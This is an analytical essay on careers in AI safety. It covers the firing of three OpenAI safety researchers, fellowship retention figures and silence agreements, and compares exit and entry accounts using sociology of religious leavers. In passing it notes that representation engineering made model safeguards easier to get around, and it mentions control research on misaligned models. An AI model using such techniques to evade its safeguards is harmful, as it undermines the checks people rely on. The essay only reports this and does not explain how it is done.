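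Irving changed his mind about where safety research should be done, though not about the risk. When he left DeepMind, he thought he was giving up technical safety research to advise on policy. He believed that most of the research he cared about belonged inside AI companies, which have the best models and the most computing power. He now calls this "a bad take". Some research is easiest to do inside a company, such as work that needs full access to the inner workings of the newest models. But people who do it easily come to see it as the part that matters, and Irving thinks a degree of groupthink narrows the approaches that companies try.

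Benton's essay is about holding companies to account, so Irving's point adds a second reason for a safety researcher to work elsewhere. Irving will soon need staff and donors for an independent organisation, so he has an interest in saying that such organisations matter. But he has worked at OpenAI, at DeepMind and in government, and few people are better placed to compare them.

### Three researchers whom OpenAI fired

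OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and the news came out on 1 October. That day the company told CBS News that an investigation had confirmed that they handled sensitive information outside its procedures (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the Wall Street Journal had reported that they allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

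The three denied wrongdoing in an open letter on 8 October. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives more of their side. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, but had given him no details. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems easy to monitor. The letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

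OpenAI answered the next day that the three had committed a "breach of trust" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It wasn't more specific.

The two accounts overlap more than their tone suggests. Both concern material that staff shared with people outside the company, but they differ on whether it was sensitive and whether the rules allowed staff to share it. An employee can break a real rule for the sake of safety, and a company can be stricter in enforcing its rules against people who have become inconvenient. An outsider would need to see both the material and the rule to judge between the accounts. OpenAI may have legitimate reasons not to publish the material, but it could still name the rule it says they broke.

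The researchers' letter dealt more with what would happen after they left than with their own jobs. They feared that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak openly, and urged OpenAI to keep the promise it had made only a few weeks earlier to let outside safety monitors in. Even an evaluator with an employee's access relies on employees to explain what it is looking at, and they will be more careful about what they explain if they think they could lose their jobs over it.

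## How many people leave, and how far their accounts can be trusted

If OpenAI's remaining safety staff are now afraid to speak openly, outsiders will learn less about why any of them leave later. Outsiders already know very little about how many people leave AI safety work, since nobody seems to keep a count. The closest substitutes come from training programmes, whose staff and funders want to know where former participants ended up.

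### How many stay

For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay looked at the LinkedIn profiles of 647 past participants in nine fellowships, including MATS, that Clay thought could lead straight to a job. About 80 percent were working in AI safety, most of them at non-profits. Several readers were surprised that the share was so high. Clay used AI tools to extract some of the data, then judged fairly quickly, by eye and without a formal definition, whether each person worked in AI safety. Clay thinks the figure is roughly right but warns against treating it as a firm conclusion.

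The bigger problem is who was in the sample. Clay could find only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and estimated that these were a third to half of all alumni. Clay had 218 MATS profiles, while MATS counted 446 fellows by the start of 2026. Someone who has given up on AI safety has less reason to advertise a fellowship in it, although a competitive one might still impress an ordinary software company. The profiles also include people who were still on a fellowship. Seventy-two people, or 11.1 percent, had done another fellowship afterwards, which counts as staying but can also mean that the earlier one didn't lead to a job. One reader thought this was harmless, because some people need six months to change careers and others need three.

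In the first half of 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran between the winter of 2021–22 and the summer of 2023. It received 72 replies, a response rate of 46 percent. MATS reported that 78 percent of respondents were working on alignment. This figure combines the 49 percent who had jobs or internships in alignment or AI control (research on limiting the harm that a misaligned model could do) with the 29 percent who were doing alignment research independently. Only one respondent (1.4 percent) worked on capabilities.

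The 72 MATS alumni who responded were 46 percent of a total of about 157. Of those 72, 56 (78 percent) were working on alignment. The share of all alumni working on alignment depends heavily on what the other 85 or so were doing.

| If the 85 who didn't reply were ... | Alumni in alignment work, out of 157 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| all doing something else | 56 | 36% |
| half as likely to be in alignment as those who replied | 89 | 57% |
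| just as likely as those who replied | 122 | 78% |
| all in alignment | 141 | 90% |

The top and bottom rows are far-fetched, but they are the only limits that follow from the replies alone. Of the middle two figures, 57 percent seems at least as believable as 78 percent, because people who have left the field have little reason to fill in a form about a programme they attended two years ago.

Counting independent researchers in the 78 percent also makes them look more secure than they are. rmoehn would have counted as one in 2019, a few months before giving up. One alumnus told MATS that they had been applying for AI safety positions for years, found short-term grants too stressful, and were starting to doubt that they would make a difference. Another said the programme had made them feel they had no place in the AI safety community. So the survey did reach a few people who were close to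 leaving. Not everyone outside the 78 percent had left, though. One was a postdoctoral researcher in another subject who still thought about alignment in their spare time.

The figure for capabilities work is even less reliable. MATS first published it as 7 percent and listed five people, but then found that two of them hadn't finished the programme in the period the survey covered. Two of the remaining three had replied only in September 2024, too late for the statistics, which left one person out of 72. Including those two would roughly triple the figure, to three out of 74, or 4.1 percent, but MATS thinks this would mislead because it left out other late replies too.

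The number who have crossed over also depends on what counts as capabilities work. MATS quotes how the three alumni described their jobs. One was on the "pretraining team at Anthropic", the kind of work that Jacob Coxon later gave up as dangerous. Another combined alignment with pretraining there, and the third worked at an incubator with start-ups meant to boost AI safety. Only the first job is plainly capabilities work. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, went further in January 2026, telling the Cognitive Revolution podcast in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that "all safety work is capabilities work". On that view it hardly makes sense to ask how many people have crossed over, but most people would still want to know how many alumni now help to train bigger models.

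Other estimates are higher than 1.4 percent. Clay roughly estimated that 4.5 percent of fellows, or about 30 people, worked at the leading AI companies outside their safety teams, though this could include policy and operations staff. Someone writing for MATS has since said that, in its longer-term career data, eight alumni work in safety for every one in capabilities. If about 80 percent work in safety, then about 10 percent work in capabilities, about seven times the share in the 2024 survey.

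### Newer figures

In its call for applications to its summer 2026 programme, MATS wrote that about 80 percent of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. MATS explained in another notice that this figure covered people who finished before 2025, which is reasonable, since many of the newest graduates are still looking for work. An older MATS report covered fellows whose research it had supported for an extra period. Within five months, 61 percent of them were working full-time on AI safety and another 22 percent were doing something related to it. About a sixth were doing neither, even though these fellows had chosen to carry on.

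MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies, mostly from recent groups. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer, so it treats the results as an upper limit. The results are also hard to interpret. The rows of its table add up to 101 of 106 people at AI safety organisations and 86 of 106 at frontier labs, the companies with the most capable models, so at least 81 people would have to be in both groups. That could happen if the table counts safety staff at frontier labs in both, but then about four fifths of the 106 worked at a handful of companies, whereas Clay found most alumni in the field at non-profits. The summary below the table gives a different range for AI safety organisations, 50 to 80 percent or more.

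The 80 percent figure may not hold for people finishing now, even if it was right for those who finished before 2025. One researcher estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026, and Kidd puts the whole field at 2,000 to 4,000 full-time workers. To take in 80 percent of 2,000 people, the field would need 1,600 openings in about a year, which is 40 percent of its current size even if it has 4,000 workers. Some people complete two fellowships, so the true number of newcomers is smaller, but there would still be far fewer openings than needed.

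None of these figures measures how often people leave the field. Someone outside it may have left, may never have got a job in it, or may be about to return. Kidd wrote that producing a researcher takes a long time, "with a high drop-out rate", but gave no figure for that rate.

Loss of belief is even harder to count, because people's job titles don't show what they believe. In *Simon Lermen's Shortform*, Lermen describes polling MATS fellows about a new book by Eliezer Yudkowsky. A significant minority seemed to have pre-ordered it, which Lermen took as a fairly good sign of who was seriously engaging with existential risk. The measure is rough, since plenty of people who fear AI don't pre-order books about it. But some fellows probably never believed in the risk, so they had no belief to lose, and they still count as staying. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Kidd for the podcast, said he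 was surprised by how little people's estimates of doom seem to move up or down. If his impression is right, full deconversion is rare among people in the field, though people who have stopped worrying are also less likely to keep talking to him about it.

### People who never appear in the figures

Surveys of alumni miss applicants who were never accepted. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, a LessWrong post from December 2026, Garg reports spending several months applying for positions in AI safety, mostly without success. Garg used the many project descriptions read during that time to analyse what four programmes were training people to do. Most people who give up at this stage have no job to resign from and no obvious occasion to write about leaving.

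An evaluation specialist who audited 17 AI safety training programmes in 2026 found that none had published a follow-up of rejected applicants, and only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results. The specialist suggested a fairly cheap follow-up using the scores that programmes already give applicants. They could take the people who just missed a place and those who just got one, and look up what both groups were doing 18 months later. The two groups should be similar in ability, so a difference between them would mostly reflect the programme. The comparison would also show how many of those who just missed a place entered AI safety work by another route. Most programmes are too small to do this alone and would have to pool their records. They would also need to settle whether they may use old applications for research.

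Kidd had several objections to a more demanding version, in which MATS would choose among good applicants by lottery. He said mentors volunteer their time and want to pick their own fellows, and that results would take six to 18 months when the field might have only a few years. But looking up past applicants requires no change to admissions, and the delay has already passed for anyone who applied in 2024.

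People who did have jobs may leave silently because speaking up could harm their careers or relationships. According to Transformer, it would be hard to find an AI safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area without close friends, colleagues or lovers at the same office or at one of the leading companies. Much of the field's funding comes from a small group of donors. One former OpenAI employee, who described how the company vetted research papers, asked Transformer for anonymity for fear of professional retaliation. Anyone who may want a reference, a grant or continued social invitations has a reason to give a neutral explanation for leaving, such as "taking some time off".

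The people who publish are therefore a poor sample of those who leave. If, for example, people who leave in protest are far more likely to write about it than people who can't find work, published accounts will overstate the share of departures that are protests.

| Reason for leaving | People who leave | Chance of publishing an account | Accounts published |
|---|---|---|---|
| No money or job | 150 | 2% | 3 |
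| Doubts about the risk or the work | 40 | 10% | 4 |
| Protest against an employer | 10 | 50% | 5 |

Someone who read all 12 accounts would conclude that protest was the most common reason, at 42 percent, when it explained 5 percent of departures. A reader who knew how likely people were to publish for each reason could divide each count by that probability to recover the true numbers, but nobody knows those probabilities for AI safety. Public accounts therefore show which reasons exist, but very little about how common each one is.

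### Agreements not to criticise

Some people stay silent because they signed an agreement to do so. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to agree never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which for many employees was worth far more than their salary.

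Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, expecting to lose equity that he said made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. Sam Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. Less than a week after the first report, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their equity, and released them from the promise unless the company had made the same promise to them.

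OpenAI may well be right that it never used the power, but the threat could work without being carried out, and the secrecy clause hid its effect. An outsider who saw few former staff criticising OpenAI in 2023 couldn't tell whether the rest were content, indifferent or bound by contract. Silence from that period is therefore almost no evidence that people left on good terms.

After the release, some people still didn't feel free to speak. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to stop using such agreements to suppress concerns about risk. Six signed anonymously, including two who had already left OpenAI. The following month, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged on LessWrong that some of his company's severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement terms, and said the company was removing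 them.

Former staff also still have to keep real company secrets. An honest account can therefore be vague, because someone may be unable to describe the event that changed their mind. Vagueness alone is not good evidence that nothing happened, or that something terrible did.

### What sociologists learned from other leavers

Sociologists have argued for decades about how far to believe people who leave religions. Bryan Wilson, a British sociologist, thought researchers couldn't readily treat a hostile former member as a reliable witness, because that person has a past to justify and often a grievance. But people who stay also have something to justify, and rejecting the accounts of those who left would give researchers only one side.

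In a 1996 conference paper, Benjamin Zablocki compared accounts of life in a religious community from people who had left and people who had stayed, and found them about equally reliable. This supports listening to both groups, though either could still be wrong about some things, and the finding may not hold for other communities. It also concerns only what people reported about the group, so a leaver could describe the daily routine accurately and still be mistaken about why they left.

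For *Becoming an Ex* (1988), Helen Rose Fuchs Ebaugh, a former nun, interviewed 185 people who had given up an important role, such as nun, doctor, convict or spouse. They typically began with doubts, then looked at alternatives, reached a turning point, and finally had to build a life as an "ex" while others still saw them partly in terms of their old role. The turning point was often something small, or a convenient excuse, that let them announce a decision they had nearly made already.

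This is a good reason not to mistake the event that set off an exit for its cause. Richard Ngo's research team broke up and rmoehn's grant ran out, but either of them could have carried on in some form. Their doubts or tiredness may have mattered more than the event that determined when they left. Ebaugh talked to people who had left, but plenty of others presumably had the same doubts, considered the same alternatives and stayed, so her stages can't be used to predict who will leave.

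Most people who leave voluntarily also seem less bitter than the famous cases suggest. In a study published in 1984, Stuart Wright interviewed 45 people who had voluntarily left one of three controversial religious movements, including the Unification Church and the Hare Krishna movement. When asked how they felt about having belonged, 30 of them (67 percent) said they were wiser for the experience, four (9 percent) felt that the group had duped or brainwashed them, and three (7 percent) were angry. The sample is too small for the exact percentages to mean much, but the difference is too large to put down to chance. The study left out people whose families had forced them to leave, who might well have answered differently.

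The exit accounts of rmoehn and the Canadian developer resemble those of Wright's 30. Both thought they had made mistakes, but neither felt cheated.

David Bromley explains why the angry minority gets so much attention. In *The Politics of Religious Apostasy* (1998) he distinguishes three ways of leaving, which depend as much on the group's standing in society as on the leaver's feelings. A defector leaves quietly, on terms the organisation can accept. A whistleblower works with an outside authority to expose particular practices. An apostate, in Bromley's sense, joins the group's organised opponents and tells a story that helps their cause. The opponents influence that story because they choose which former members get a platform, and stories of deception and escape are the most useful to them. An apostate may be telling the truth, but unlike a defector's account, theirs has been selected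 and influenced by the group's opponents.

Geoffrey Irving, who left the AI Security Institute with an invitation to apply for his job, is a clear defector. Coxon is harder to classify. He complained about companies racing each other, which isn't specific misconduct that a regulator could investigate, and he announced no alliance with anyone. Politicians and campaigners took up his warning anyway, and readers then mostly saw versions of it that suited somebody's argument.

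An account can also be shaped by the group the writer still belongs to. In *Accounting for Conversion* (1978), James Beckford analysed how Jehovah's Witnesses described their conversions. They tended to describe conversion as a gradual achievement through study and effort, with few sudden revelations, which matched their organisation's teaching about how people come to the truth. Beckford didn't accuse them of lying. Converts learn what counts as a proper conversion along with the group's other teachings, and this shapes how they remember their own.

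On LessWrong, a proper change of mind is one in which a person meets new evidence, revises an estimate and admits the error. Someone who left because they disliked their manager may sincerely come to remember the exit as a series of revised estimates. rmoehn's changing diagnoses show how easily a sincere person can give different accounts of the same exit.

### Where the comparison with religion fails

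A strict religious movement may provide its members with a home, work, friends and a faith, so leaving it means losing most of these together. People in AI safety can more easily give up one and keep the others. Most of those who publicly left AI companies in 2026 kept their belief and many of their friends. They resemble a priest who leaves a diocese because it isn't devout enough, so studies of people who lost their faith are of little help in understanding them.

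People who leave a commune often have no savings and a gap in their employment history. A safety researcher who moves to capabilities work, by contrast, may get a large pay rise, while one who resigns from an AI company may give up more than most people earn in a lifetime. Money therefore deserves much more attention in these accounts than it usually gets in studies of religious leavers, as the argument over Mechanize showed.

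AI safety also makes claims that events can test. Tamay Besiroglu, for example, said in 2025 that an AI finishing an unfamiliar video game would change his mind. Scholars of religion mostly lack this way of judging people's reasons, since nobody can give a date by which salvation will have failed to happen. The central claim about extinction is an exception, because nobody would survive to confirm it, and people who doubt it can always say that the test hasn't happened yet.

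People in the field at least sometimes argue with those who leave instead of shunning them. Someone who posts a deconversion account on the EA Forum can expect dozens of objections and perhaps a job offer. Holly Elmore's reply to Besiroglu shows that this tolerance has limits.

### Checking an account

Readers can often check an account of leaving against other evidence. The most useful evidence is something dated that the person wrote before leaving, because people adjust their memories to fit what they believe now, usually without noticing. Ngo could check his memory against an old downvote, and Paul Christiano could check his against forecasts from 2018. If nothing from the time survives, a reader can still accept that the person holds the view today, but should be less sure about when or why they came to hold it.

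Readers should also ask what the person gained or lost by leaving. Giving up a lot of money is good evidence that someone is sincere, because few people would give up that much to say something they didn't believe, but it isn't evidence that they are right. Gains don't prove insincerity, but they suggest where to look for wishful thinking. Relief from guilt, which the former employee of an effective altruist organisation described, is also a gain. The same question applies to people who stay, who usually have a salary to protect.

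A leaver's account is much more credible when a colleague who disagrees with the decision to leave confirms the facts. Support from a friend who shares the leaver's opinion adds little, since the two may have talked each other into it. After Nate Soares replied to Jessica Taylor's account of MIRI, readers could be fairly confident that some of the disputed conversations had happened, and they knew which part to doubt.

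Coxon's resignation is a convenient test because much about it is public. In *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) attribute it to his concern that AI could cause human extinction. That is accurate but leaves out his objection to the race between companies.

The main weakness in the evidence is a lack of dated writing. Reports say he had known about the danger since his schooldays, but that doesn't explain why he took two jobs training models before resigning. He may have changed his mind about the risk, the company or his own part in it, and a post from 2024 or 2025 might show which.

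His gains and losses are clearer. He gave up his Anthropic shares and risked a loss on his OpenAI shares, which would probably fall in value if governments did what he wanted. He gained an enormous audience but had little reason to expect one, since earlier resignations had drawn far less attention. So he very likely meant what he wrote.

*AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026) reports that a colleague of Coxon's who still works at Anthropic agreed with him. Their agreement about the danger is weak support, because people at the same company read the same research and hear the same arguments. Sam Marks's post is more useful because it supports Coxon's description of why people at Anthropic continue their work. Marks had no obvious interest in making his employer look reckless, so the description is probably fair.

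None of these checks can show whether the race will end in disaster. The security experts Hall consulted thought the incidents on record justified tighter oversight rather than panic.

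## What exit accounts report that entry accounts leave out

Readers can apply the same checks to people who explain why they joined AI safety. Like exit accounts, entry accounts can include personal motives such as money, tiredness and vanity alongside arguments. For example, Irpan's 2024 post announcing a move from robotics to Google DeepMind's safety team starts with "boring personal reasons".

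Irpan had been on the robotics team for eight years, longer than any of the last three managers, and wanted a change. The change would have happened about three years earlier if Irpan's team hadn't won the MIT Mystery Hunt, a puzzle competition whose winners have to write the next one. Writing the hunt took up all of 2022, and recovering took much of 2023. Irpan also had enough of a safety net to cope if the new career failed.

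Robotics was moving away from reinforcement learning, Irpan's favourite method, towards methods that imitate examples. Irpan was also more interested in how agents make decisions than in hardware, and expected software-only agents to work before robots did.

Developers often train a system towards something slightly different from what they want, and catch the resulting problems by watching it closely. Irpan doubts that this will still work when systems are better than people, or produce millions of items a second for people to review. After considering a series of questions, such as whether AI will develop goals, seek power and succeed in getting it, Irpan put the chance of AI wrecking everything at about 2 percent. That is closer to Young's final estimate of 1 percent than to his initial 5 percent, but Irpan considered the risk high enough to be worth working on.

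### Comparing the two kinds of account

Thirteen other people who joined the field, or were trying to, have written or spoken about it, mostly in 2025 and 2026. Some are as frank as Irpan about their old jobs. In *What I plan on doing with my life*, a programmer who had joined a startup at 18 describes quitting in December 2025 to focus on AI safety and learn more about the world, having found it very hard to care about the work by the last year. The Canadian developer was burnt out from coding before trying AI policy. Most people who join AI safety are also leaving something else, and they tend to be candid about what they are leaving.

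The table shows how many of the fourteen, and how many of eight people who left, clearly mention each of seven matters. Seven of the eight have already been discussed: rmoehn, the Canadian developer, Barnett, Ngo, Benton, the former employee of an effective altruist organisation, and the writer of *Three biases that made me believe in AI risk*. The eighth is t14n, the writer of *t14n's Shortform*, who became convinced around 2018 that AI safety mattered and spent much of their studies and career looking for a role. t14n gave up after concluding that "no institutions or organizations need my help".

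| Matter | Entry accounts (of 14) | Exit accounts (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 2, as savings to fall back on | 5, mostly as grants or pay |
| Place and family | 1 | 2 |
| Prestige | 1 | 2 |
| Personal ties | 4, as help | 5, often as dependence or pressure |
| Poor feedback | 0 | 2 |
| Doubts about the arguments for AI risk | 2 | 2 |
| Possible harm done by the work | 1 | 3 |

Each number is a minimum, so a low number is weak evidence that people kept quiet. The eight leavers also can't show what is typical, because they were chosen to be varied and each one accounts for 12.5 percentage points of a share.

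Some of the apparent difference comes from comparing stories about beliefs with stories about jobs. In *The Education of a Doomer*, Borretti (2026) explains how he went from optimism about AI to extreme concern. He takes one subject at a time, including economics and alignment, and begins each with what he used to believe and why. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments* describes a change in the opposite direction, which its writer credits to the physicist David Deutsch and a series of YouTube videos. The writer also complains that people imagine minds inside language models without having defined what a person is. Both writers mostly give arguments, as one would expect when someone explains a belief. rmoehn had to explain why a career had ended, and so also mentions studying Japanese, doing sports and needing about 8.5 hours of sleep a night.

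Where a real difference remains between exit and entry accounts, people joining may be hiding something, they may not know it yet, or people leaving may be exaggerating it to justify their decision. The best explanation depends on the topic.

### Prestige and money

People have obvious reasons to hide a wish for status when they write about joining the field. Many are still looking for work, and admitting that they want to feel important probably wouldn't impress employers who may read their accounts. Abdul Aal, who was still trying to enter the field, describes curiosity turning into conviction, and conviction into commitment. In *From comfort zone to frontiers of impact* (2025), someone changing careers late in life describes adding AI safety courses to a résumé partly to show they were serious.

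In *I got into AI at the worst time possible*, a would-be entrant wants more people to work on saving the world but admits that a selfish, vain part of them sees newcomers and thinks, "Oh, great. More competition."

Leavers can exaggerate their vanity too. Saying they believed in AI risk only because it made them feel significant lets them drop the belief without answering the arguments for it. Ngo's admission that he was drawn by money and prestige also supports his theory that alignment researchers deceived themselves. Still, people rarely volunteer embarrassing admissions that aren't at least partly true. It seems more likely that people hid these motives when they joined than that they invented them after leaving.

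Not knowing how things will turn out matters more with money. *Stop Applying And Get To Work* is by someone who spent about seven months of 2025 mainly applying for jobs and fellowships, and found it discouraging. They now advise others in that position to start useful work without waiting for approval, provided they have enough savings. This is sensible, but nobody can tell at the start how much is enough, and even rmoehn's nine months of funding were too few.

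Several of the people joining had given up a salary, so they had no pay rise to hide, but someone joining a leading AI company might have one. Ngo's motives for joining OpenAI in 2021 would be easier to judge if he had described them then instead of five years later.

The two clearest cases show little sign that leavers blame money because it is less embarrassing than lack of ability, though some might. rmoehn lists personal mistakes at length, and t14n calls the failure to find a role "clearly a skill issue", while complaining that the bar is higher for AI safety than for capabilities work.

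### Place, family and the people who help

When people start, they don't know how much their location will limit them. For example, rmoehn found out only by trying how many opportunities one misses by living in southern Japan. By contrast, a man profiled on the EA Forum allowed for his family from the beginning, taking several years to move into AI safety because he had a full-time job, a spouse and two young daughters.

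In *An AI safety career switch postmortem*, the Canadian developer describes searching LinkedIn for people doing interesting policy work in Canada and enrolling in a master's programme that many of them had taken. The search showed how successful people had got their jobs, but not how many others had taken the same degree without finding such work. The developer assumed there would be vacancies, which they now call "a pretty embarrassing assumption". Counting vacancies before enrolling would have been a better test of their prospects, although the number could have changed by the time they looked for work two years later.

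Entry accounts can mislead readers in the same way. Philippon expected to need years to enter the field but found a job organising international AI policy events three months after leaving software engineering. Philippon concluded that getting into AI policy without experience is fairly easy for people who take the initiative and accept some tradeoffs, though the story might not apply to anyone else. The developer took plenty of initiative but didn't get an interview. If the developer had been hired, the same degree, internship and emails to officials would have made an encouraging story about how to get in.

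More experienced people also struggle to join the field. According to *New talent is coming to AI safety*, 13 people with an average of 15 years' professional experience described the move as their most complicated career transition.

People who leave AI safety work are more likely than people entering it to describe what happened when help ran out, or how wanting to stay on good terms with someone affected their judgment. By contrast, in the entry account *To the Bat Mobile*, someone with over a decade in social business, education and consulting thanks an adviser at 80,000 Hours (a non-profit that gives career advice), someone at Effective Altruism UK, and the facilitator of a BlueDot course.

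*Gretta Duleba's Shortform* (Duleba, 2026) describes an arrangement that could lead to either an entry or an exit account. Duleba started full-time technical alignment research in January 2026, working with John Wentworth on natural abstractions, roughly the idea that different minds tend to settle on the same basic concepts. Duleba works full time on understanding Wentworth's research, which Wentworth explains only as a side project. A few hours of explanation give Duleba about a week of material, and Duleba has spent much of the year filling gaps in background knowledge.

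rmoehn also had gaps to fill and relied heavily on one senior researcher, but Duleba may do much better. At this stage, nobody can tell a slow apprenticeship from the beginning of an exit, so Duleba isn't hiding anything by describing it as preparation.

### Feedback and doubt

Newcomers probably say little about poor feedback because they haven't experienced it yet. The late-career writer enjoyed weekly discussions in which participants tested their understanding by explaining the reading to one another. People taking a good course can find out within a week whether they have understood something, but rmoehn got no such quick answer from research.

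Of the entry accounts, Irpan's comes closest to anticipating later doubts about whether the work helps. One attraction of robotics for Irpan had been that "you cannot cheat the real world", because a method either works on a physical robot or it doesn't. Irpan thought current safety research helps to align AI that is better than humans, but accepted that people could dispute this. A doubt mentioned in passing on joining may matter far more after four years without a clear result.

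The people joining weren't noticeably more certain about AI risk. In *My AI safety independent research engineer path so far*, a software developer describes first considering the field in 2018, doubting their suitability, and deciding to switch in 2022. They were still uncertain about common claims about AI, whether the problem could be solved, and how much they could contribute. By contrast, adntaha, a student, relied partly on 80,000 Hours, which ranked power-seeking AI as the world's most pressing problem. The technical work matched the student's interests, and that was enough to settle on a career. Starting from a ranking is a reasonable way to choose what to study, but it may leave more of the argument to examine later.

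An objection that one person considers and rejects on joining can be another person's reason for leaving. Irpan thought it unlikely, though possible, that the common sense of language models might improve as they grew, so that they would correctly understand what people intended and regulation could catch the rare mistakes. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit an AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work and thought current strategies would be enough. He considered the same possibility much more likely than Irpan did.

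### Whether newcomers could know about the harm

In 2024, two years before Ngo's retrospectives, Irpan had already described much of how safety work might speed AI up, including the parts played by scaling laws and RLHF. Irpan added that better tests had helped developers improve their models faster without making them correspondingly safer. Irpan also wrote that people had adopted representation engineering, a way of studying and changing a model's internal workings, because it made the model's safeguards easier to get around.

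Irpan joined anyway, reasoning that most people in safety were either sincere or honestly confused, and that "aiming for safety while confused is better than not aiming at all". Irpan argued that people can always accuse researchers of insincerity or confusion, and that researchers can answer only through what they do afterwards.

Ngo directly challenges this in *What just happened?*, arguing that if confused safety researchers mostly make AI more capable, the world might be better off if they weren't aiming at safety at all. Irpan is right that sincerity is hard to prove, but a sincere person can still do harm. A more useful test is whether a project makes models safer by more than it speeds up their development. Neither Irpan's good impression of colleagues nor Ngo's bad one can settle that.

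People who leave may exaggerate the harm, since believing their work was harmful makes it easier to stop. But ignorance is a weaker excuse for people joining now than it was in 2018, because they can read warnings about the field, even if they disagree with them. For example, a passage in *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* warns that the field is about to repeat several mistakes, including doing "alignment research" that closely resembles capabilities work and trusting Anthropic too much, as people once trusted OpenAI.

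### When one person writes both

The best way to choose between these explanations would be to compare accounts that the same person wrote on entering the field and on leaving it. For Ngo and Barnett, the available accounts of entry are from memory. Ngo explained his motives for joining OpenAI five years after he joined, and Barnett described his first impressions of LessWrong's alignment discussions about four years after he formed them. Both may have remembered correctly, but neither account shows what he would have written at the time.

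Benton's writing from during and after his time at Anthropic allows a partial comparison. On a personal page from his time there, he described testing language models and wanting powerful machine learning to be "beneficial for humanity". After leaving, he wrote openly about the danger of extinction and described many of his former colleagues as "terrified" by the risks.

The two statements are compatible. The page was a short professional introduction, and Benton may have become more worried after writing it. But someone who already shared the fears in the essay could easily have written the earlier sentence, so a mildly worded homepage is poor evidence that an employee is calm.

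One researcher wrote about joining MIRI and then, three years later, about leaving it for Anthropic. The second post began by saying the move did not mean that the researcher had anything in particular against MIRI, endorsed everything Anthropic did, or had substantially changed their beliefs about AI safety. They evidently expected readers to draw some of these conclusions. A tactful person would write roughly the same thing whatever they thought of MIRI, though a false statement about their beliefs would be hard to keep up among colleagues.

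A single text can also be both an exit and an entry account. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) looks back on nearly seven years at the funder and explains why he is going to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. He speaks only for himself, but he discloses that he showed the post to the communications staff of both organisations before publishing it, which readers should take into account if they are looking for criticism of either employer.

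In the comments on Carlsmith's post, someone with a financial stake in Anthropic gave an unusually full list of what might bias them, including their friends, a stable high-status job, fear of hurting people's feelings and the pleasure of being in the know. They thought their shares had a tiny effect by comparison. Outsiders can't check that, but the list suggests that someone can be frank about prestige without leaving, at least when other people are questioning their judgment.

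In *Reflections on AISI*, Geoffrey Irving writes that his reasons for joining the institute still hold as he leaves it: technical safety research is moving too slowly, coordination between AI developers and society has too few resources, and governments have a huge part to play in that coordination. He was leaving for family reasons, so he didn't need to find fault with the institute to explain his decision.

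People who leave can know as little about how their decision will turn out as people who join. Another researcher left METR soon after publishing a long post about career options, studied the inner workings of AI models, and returned in August 2024. They later judged that leaving had made sense at the time but had turned out to be a mistake, and they thought less of the research ideas they had held when they wrote the post. An exit account written in their first month away would not have included what most changed their view of the decision.

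### What people say only when they join

People joining the field write more about enjoying the subject. Irpan described getting agents to choose good actions as "just a problem I'm really interested in", and wasn't calculating how much good the move would do. *My Journey Towards AI Safety Research* (Montoya, 2025) adds that everybody has a responsibility to make a positive impact on the world. By the time people leave, they may describe this responsibility as a burden, as rmoehn did.

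Newcomers also describe which of their old skills they can use. *15 unconventional ways I used my generalist background* is by a former school principal in Abu Dhabi who became an adviser on AI law and policy. Abdul Aal was relieved to find that experience with hiring, leadership and running organisations could be useful without complete retraining. Such accounts help people who assume that every job requires a machine learning degree, but they can also make it seem that people can't find work because they lack imagination, when the problem is a shortage of jobs.

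Exit accounts often leave out the case for worrying about AI. rmoehn still wanted to reduce existential risk but didn't explain why the risk was serious, and the Canadian developer said little more than that GPT-2 "properly spooked" them. They had no reason to repeat arguments they still accepted. Someone judging the danger from these accounts would therefore see the objections that changed people's minds but few of the arguments they still found convincing.

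Irpan argues that companies fix alignment problems that stop customers from paying, but will ignore harder ones and make money elsewhere. Irpan had once thought it would be best for alignment if companies released AI products whose mistakes did little damage, so that developers could learn from those mistakes. The release of ChatGPT tested this idea, and Irpan was disappointed by how little safety research followed.

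Irpan also says the move might not be permanent, and would reconsider it if there were an AI winter, a period when progress and funding dry up. Coxon's story has no dated statements like this. If Irpan does leave, readers can check whether Irpan had foreseen the reason.
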